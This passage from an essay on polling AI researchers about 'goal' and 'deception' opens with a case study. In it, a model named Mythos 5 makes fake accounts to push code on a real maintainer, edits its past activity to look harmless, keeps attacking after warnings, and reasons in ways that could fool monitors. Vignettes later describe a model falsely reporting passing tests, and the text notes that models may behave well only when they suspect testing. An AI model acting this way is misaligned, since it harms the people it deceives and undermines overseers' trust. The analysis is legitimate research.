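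The effects definition seems to give the easiest answer. The model emailed the maintainers as if it were a human user, then used a second account to vouch for its own code, which could have misled almost anyone. But the definition also requires persistence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, though the campaign against the maintainer occurred in one. Anthropic had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people before, so someone who reserves "deception" for a lasting pattern might want more evidence.

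By the lying definition, the model very probably deceived people, since it had created the accounts itself. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A researcher who thinks deception requires an internal representation of the truth could still answer "I don't know". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and acknowledges that it is unclear how to verify either.

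The intent definition requires a view about goals. AISI calls the behaviour "goal-directed deception" and says that nobody instructed the model to deceive, though in the same report it also refers more cautiously to "potentially deceptive behaviours". The stronger phrase is reasonable on the predictive account, because assuming that the model wanted its code approved explains the emails, the accounts and the edits. On the internal-state account, whether the model had that goal is an open question until someone looks inside it. Either way, if the maintainer never believed that the accounts were genuine, the model only tried to deceive him.

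Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" and often described the maintainer as simulated. Its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Even if the model had been right, fooling an AI agent into accepting bad code would arguably still be deception on the intent definition, as a feint in a football match is. Whether the situation was simulated matters more for the lying definition, because a move in a game may not be a real assertion, and it matters a great deal for how much blame the behaviour deserves.

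To find out how the model understood its situation, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, when they asked the model directly, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

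In the replays, the model's answers suggest that it believed the maintainer was real. Its actions suggest either that it didn't or that the belief made no difference to what it did. A researcher who identifies beliefs by what a model says will therefore reach a different verdict from one who identifies them by what it does, and neither can simply apply that verdict to the original run, where the model had less evidence. The investigators told the model that its targets were real during replays, where there was nobody to attack, but Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, writes that it kept attacking "even after it was told its targets were real". A vignette based on the case would have to distinguish the replays from the original run.

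Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Such reasoning could also deceive the people who read it to check that the model is safe. In an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed the problem, since the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The effects definition might count this as deception if it kept happening, but the intent definition would do so only if the model reasoned this way to mislead its overseers. The investigators think the bias more likely came from a drive to complete the task.

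The evidence gives some support to both the stable-disposition and role-play accounts. Bot Mutiny summarises Anthropic's own replays of the run. In replays from early points, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. This fits the idea that the model was playing a part in an exercise and dropped it when the exercise seemed real. Once the attack was under way, however, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. A simple role-play account doesn't predict this, and Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation.

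Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 varied simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, which suggests a fairly stable disposition, at least in hacking exercises. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another later model, Opus 5.5, never did. But the later models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. If that is why they behaved better, they may be disposed to behave well when they suspect they are being tested.

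### Illustrative questions about a goal

The Mythos 5 case would make a poor survey question by itself. Many respondents would recognise it, some work for the organisations involved, and too many facts are in doubt. An invented case can state the facts and then change one at a time. The questions below are illustrations and come from no published survey. The first one asks whether respondents agree that "the model has the goal of getting customers to fly with Northline":

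> An AI travel agent recommends the airline Northline even when other flights are cheaper and faster. It does this in every language and under every set of instructions that researchers have tried. The assumption that it wants customers to fly with Northline predicts its recommendations better than any other explanation. Researchers have found an internal state that represents the customer flying with Northline. When they change this state to represent another airline, the agent recommends that airline instead.

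Two other versions each change one condition, and respondents would compare them with the full description:

- **One setting:** The model does this, and the internal state is active, only when its instructions describe it as a loyal Northline employee. Otherwise it recommends the best flight.
- **No internal state:** A thorough search finds no such state. The recommendations come from many separate habits, one for each route, but the assumption about Northline still predicts them best.

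In a final version, included as a check, the model recommends whichever airline comes first in its list. This is usually Northline, but the model stops recommending Northline when researchers reorder the list. Hardly anyone should say that this model has a goal of selling Northline tickets.

| Version | Predictive | Internal state | Stable disposition | Strict role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
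| One setting | Yes, in that setting | Yes, in that setting | No | No |
| No internal state | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| List order | No | No | No | No |

Someone who answers "no" throughout may hold the strict role-play account, or may think that no AI system has goals. A second statement, "The model is playing a character that has this goal", would help separate these views. It would also identify moderate supporters of the role-play account, who should accept the statement for the version with one setting and probably reject it for the full description.

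Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about cheese applies here too. A respondent might say that the model's real goal is to please Northline's owners, and that selling tickets is only a means. The survey could ask what the model would recommend if the owners sold Northline and bought a rival. Two people who both answered "yes" to the original question might make opposite predictions, which would show that they attributed different goals to the model.

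### Illustrative questions about deception

For deception, it is tempting to ask whether a model "tried to deceive" someone, because this covers failed attempts like the one against the maintainer. But "tried" already suggests an aim, so it would push respondents towards the intent definition. It is better to describe a case in which the user ends up with a false belief, and ask whether "the model deceived the user":

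> A model writes a program for a user and runs ten tests on it. Three fail, but the model reports that all ten passed, and the user believes it. The model's internal activity represents the three tests as failed. Another internal state, which represents the user accepting the program, causes the model to report success. Each such report raises the model's score. The model has misled users this way in most of its recent tasks.

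These versions each change one part:

- **Honest mistake:** The model misread the results, and its internal activity represents all ten tests as passed.
- **No benefit:** Reports of success don't affect the model's score.
- **No false statement:** The model says only that seven tests passed, and the user wrongly assumes that there were no others.
- **No internal aim:** No internal state represents what the user will do. Assuming that the model wants the user to accept the program still predicts its reports better than any other explanation.
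- **Single case:** The model has never misled another user.

| Version | Intent | Lying | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | No | No | Yes |
| No benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No false statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| No internal aim | Depends on the account of goals | Yes | Yes |
| Single case | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three definitions mentions a benefit to the model, so respondents should give the same answer to the version without the higher score. If their answers differ, some may think of deception as something done for gain. Others may treat the higher score as further evidence of an aim, although the vignette already describes one. The vignette doesn't call the score a "benefit" because that would assume the model wants it.

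Moral judgement could also influence the answers. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms inside a model. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal information, but only the first is clearly objectionable. A survey could describe the same false test report to all respondents, but tell half that it led to harm and the other half that it was harmless. It could then ask everyone whether the model deceived the user and, separately, whether making the report was morally wrong. If the first group said more often that the model deceived the user, some people would be using "deceived" partly to express disapproval.

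The version with no internal aim connects the questions about goals to the questions about deception. Suppose 100 respondents follow the intent definition in all the other versions. Half of them said earlier that the travel agent had no goal when researchers could find no internal state, and the other half said it had one. If they are consistent, the first 50 should now say the model did not deceive the user, and the other 50 should say it did. Their apparent disagreement about deception would then be a disagreement about goals.

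If 30 people in each half said that the model had deceived the user, their views about goals would not be affecting their answers about deception. They might be switching to the effects definition when the facts about the model's internals are unfamiliar, or answering by instinct. The surveyors could then point out the connection and ask whether they want to revise either answer.

Respondents who answer the questions about goals first may then use the word "deception" more consistently with those answers than they do in their everyday work. The organisers should therefore ask a random half of the respondents the deception questions first. If the link between the two sets of answers is much weaker in that half, researchers' views on goals probably have little effect on how they normally use the word.

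## Is polling a young field worthwhile, and what other methods are there?

Interpretability researchers are still working out what their basic terms mean, so a large survey about features, goals or deception might come too early. It could entrench a bad definition, give a majority more authority than it deserves, or go out of date within months. It would also take time that researchers could spend on experiments.

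### Could a survey do harm?

If 70% of interpretability researchers endorsed one definition of "feature", reviewers might start to expect it, and anyone with a better definition would have to argue against a published majority. There is little direct evidence that surveys hold research back this way, but a questionnaire can misrepresent an idea that doesn't fit its categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, one of which was harm to AI systems themselves. Their severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of which treated AI systems as possible victims, so experts had to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing, not a view of how much the risk matters. Saeri and colleagues omit the item from their main figures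 and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that experts consider it unimportant.

Critics of the PhilPapers surveys made a similar complaint about fixed answer options. Vignettes reduce this problem because respondents don't have to choose a definition. Organisers can also publish respondents' objections alongside the percentages and state that they aren't recommending a definition.

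Policymakers may still treat a majority as proof. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson et al., 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently, and in 38 the participants had no say in the design. Yet US government documents on AI often cite survey results, and surveys have influenced British policy and the plans of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk of error is greatest for small groups. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% in one case and 6% in another, with no such discrepancy for the ethnic majority.

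Later work suggests that expert surveys have similar problems. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Their conclusion uses that line to argue for urgent action without repeating the caveat about the scale, though they may well be right about the action. Experts can also be wrong as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts that had come due by mid-2025 and found that both domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress.

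Publishing the majority view might also make researchers conform to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that people on both sides of the debate about extinction expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That could be deference, but the institute thinks they would more likely treat a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Keeping opinions unpublished wouldn't remove the pressure to conform, because alignment researchers already guess what the majority thinks. AE Studio's survey suggests that they often guess wrong, so some may be conforming to views that most of their peers don't hold.

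### How quickly do the answers go out of date?

Forecasts about AI can become outdated before the survey closes. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

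Broader opinions change more slowly. The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Of the panellists who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. But one point is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so a forecast could stay within that range and still change substantially.

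Views about what counts as a goal shouldn't change with every new model, but a new tool or a widely discussed incident could shift them. Organisers can track such shifts by repeating a few questions word for word every year or two. This would also show whether publishing the first results had changed what researchers believe about one another, which PhilPapers missed the chance to check.

### Would experiments be a better use of the time?

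The experts on Murphy and colleagues' forecasting panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. If 200 interpretability researchers each spent that long, they would spend about 147 hours in total, or nearly four weeks of one person's work, and the organisers would need much more time than that.

This could still save time overall, because an experiment can't settle a dispute about words. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, point out that some scientific conflicts are illusory and persist because nobody clarifies what the disagreement is about. A team might spend a year testing whether SAE units reappear after retraining, and then learn that half its critics never thought features had to be reproducible. The objection is much stronger against surveys that ask for opinions on something researchers could measure instead.

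### Asking the same experts again

In a Delphi study, experts answer a set of questions anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons people gave, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group.

Saeri and colleagues used this method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert assessed severity only for risks they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. In the second and third rounds, they saw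 charts of the group's ratings and their colleagues' comments, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

On average, respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With precautions, only five risks remained above 10%, including AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues counted a vulnerability or responsibility rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of the answers were at the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain some of this gap, because "extremely" is the top answer and nobody can disagree by going higher.

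Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most of the remaining disputes about who is vulnerable. Disputes about responsibility, such as how far to blame a company that supplies computing power for harm that other companies' systems cause, depend more on values. They call these "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves".

A Delphi study can clear up misunderstandings because participants can answer again after seeing that others understood a question differently. But this may not be enough if the question itself is faulty. For example, when rating responsibility for risks to AI welfare, some experts had harm to AI systems in mind and others harm to humans. The method also can't easily separate persuasion from conformity, since an expert may move towards the median either because they read a good argument or only because they noticed they were outnumbered.

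### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree plan a study together. Before collecting data, they write down what each side predicts and which results would count against it. A neutral arbiter often settles arguments about the design.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest examples. Supporters of the two theories and a neutral group agreed on the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Neutral teams then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

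Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 electrodes there registered the first burst, but none registered both at the predicted times. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, and that areas there would stay synchronised. The activity lasted as predicted, but without the sustained synchronisation. This second failure is weaker evidence than the first, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the synchronisation should have appeared.

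Even so, neither side lost outright. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. The experiment tested each theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness arises, so theorists could revise those predictions and keep the mathematical core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration, warns that in a young field, a test for which every theory makes a prediction may not address the central claims of any of them. Interpretability researchers could easily have this problem. Those who think features are real parts of a network might make the same prediction about almost any single experiment as those who think features are useful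 descriptions.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023, but without an experiment. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and worried participants a median of 31.

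The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the small fall wasn't entirely due to the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The best crux the two groups shared was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

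The project helped explain the disagreement. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was an unlikely cause. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, their medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed much more about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Some of that 405-year gap could come from different understandings of "displace". One reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that really represented their interests.

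Such modest changes of mind seem to be typical. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences, and 29 replied. About 34% said someone had changed their mind, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponent's view more than their own. They found these projects harder than ordinary ones, but 27 of the 29 would do another. These answers are probably too positive, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

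### Stating beliefs about results that don't exist yet

Conditional forecasting is quicker. People estimate the probability of some outcome, then estimate it again supposing that a particular result has come in. If two groups disagree at first but agree once they suppose the result, that result is relevant to their dispute.

In August 2025, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, published a pilot study it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting about a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, closing most of the gap. Supposing a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a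 day, made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to do well on it.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can match humans on the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but that holds only if AI succeeds. The answers have to fit together, because for any outcome *H* and result *E*,

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* if not *E*)

This example treats each group's medians as one person's answers and assumes that both people gave AI a 25% chance of succeeding, which is an invented figure. For the superforecasters, 8% = 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × *x*, so *x*, their estimate if AI failed, would be about 4.7%. The same calculation gives about 19.8% for the experts. The gap between them, now 12 points, would shrink to 2.5 if AI succeeded and grow to about 15 if AI failed, and the weighted average of the two is still 12. Two people can expect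 a result to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is, which is why adversarial collaborators look for predictions that conflict.

The two groups in the pilot also disagreed about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had sped up tenfold. This may be partly because they imagined different scenarios. The experts generally assumed that a threefold speed-up meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The pilot had 18 participants, and only one of its eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, so the numbers are only suggestive.

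A conditional question could also test how people use a concept. For example, respondents could say whether the model in the maze had the goal of collecting the useless key, and then whether they would change their answer if researchers found an internal state that represented the key and steered the model towards it. Someone who changed from "no" to "yes" would be waiting for evidence, while someone who still answered "no" probably has a stricter definition of a goal or thinks that models can't have goals at all.

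### What a consensus document leaves out

Governments and conferences often prefer to publish a joint statement. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities in AI safety and was written after a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee of eight wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, then revised it several times in response to participants' comments. The aim was to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

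This is a sensible way to tell a government what to fund. It reveals much less about where researchers disagree, because contributors to a joint text resolve objections by rewording the passage until everyone can accept it. In the glossary, for example, Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "non-equivalent definitions" and say that theirs are no better than the alternatives. They define alignment as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values", and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A researcher who cares only about behaviour could accept this, and so could one who thinks that good behaviour proves little about a model's goals. The glossary also uses "goals" to define both intelligence and AI agents, but has no entry for "goal".

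A survey could start from such a document and ask the same participants to rank the priorities privately, guess how their colleagues would rank them, and say what they take "goals" to mean.

### Matching the method to the disagreement

If a survey finds two camps that use a word in the same way but expect different things of real models, an adversarial collaboration is worth considering. Collecting conditional forecasts first takes little effort and shows, before anyone builds an experiment, whether any feasible one would change people's minds. If even the best experiment would close only 5% of the gap, as in the project on AI risk, the camps may differ in their whole outlook.

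When researchers are all uncertain, there are no opponents to recruit, so a different method is needed. A Delphi study is useful when people have different evidence about the question. For example, researchers at one company may know of cases in which SAEs failed, while academics know of similar failures with older methods. But if nobody has relevant evidence, further rounds may produce agreement that isn't based on knowledge. In that case, conditional forecasts can help to choose the first experiment by showing which result would move people furthest from "I don't know".

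Organisers can first try to resolve a verbal dispute without these methods, by replacing the disputed word and asking again. A Delphi study could do the same between rounds if its organisers were willing to rewrite the question. Adversarial collaborators may discover the problem while planning, as did one participant who told Isch and colleagues that the two sides had been measuring their variables differently. If they don't notice, they may run an excellent experiment and still disagree about whether it found any features.
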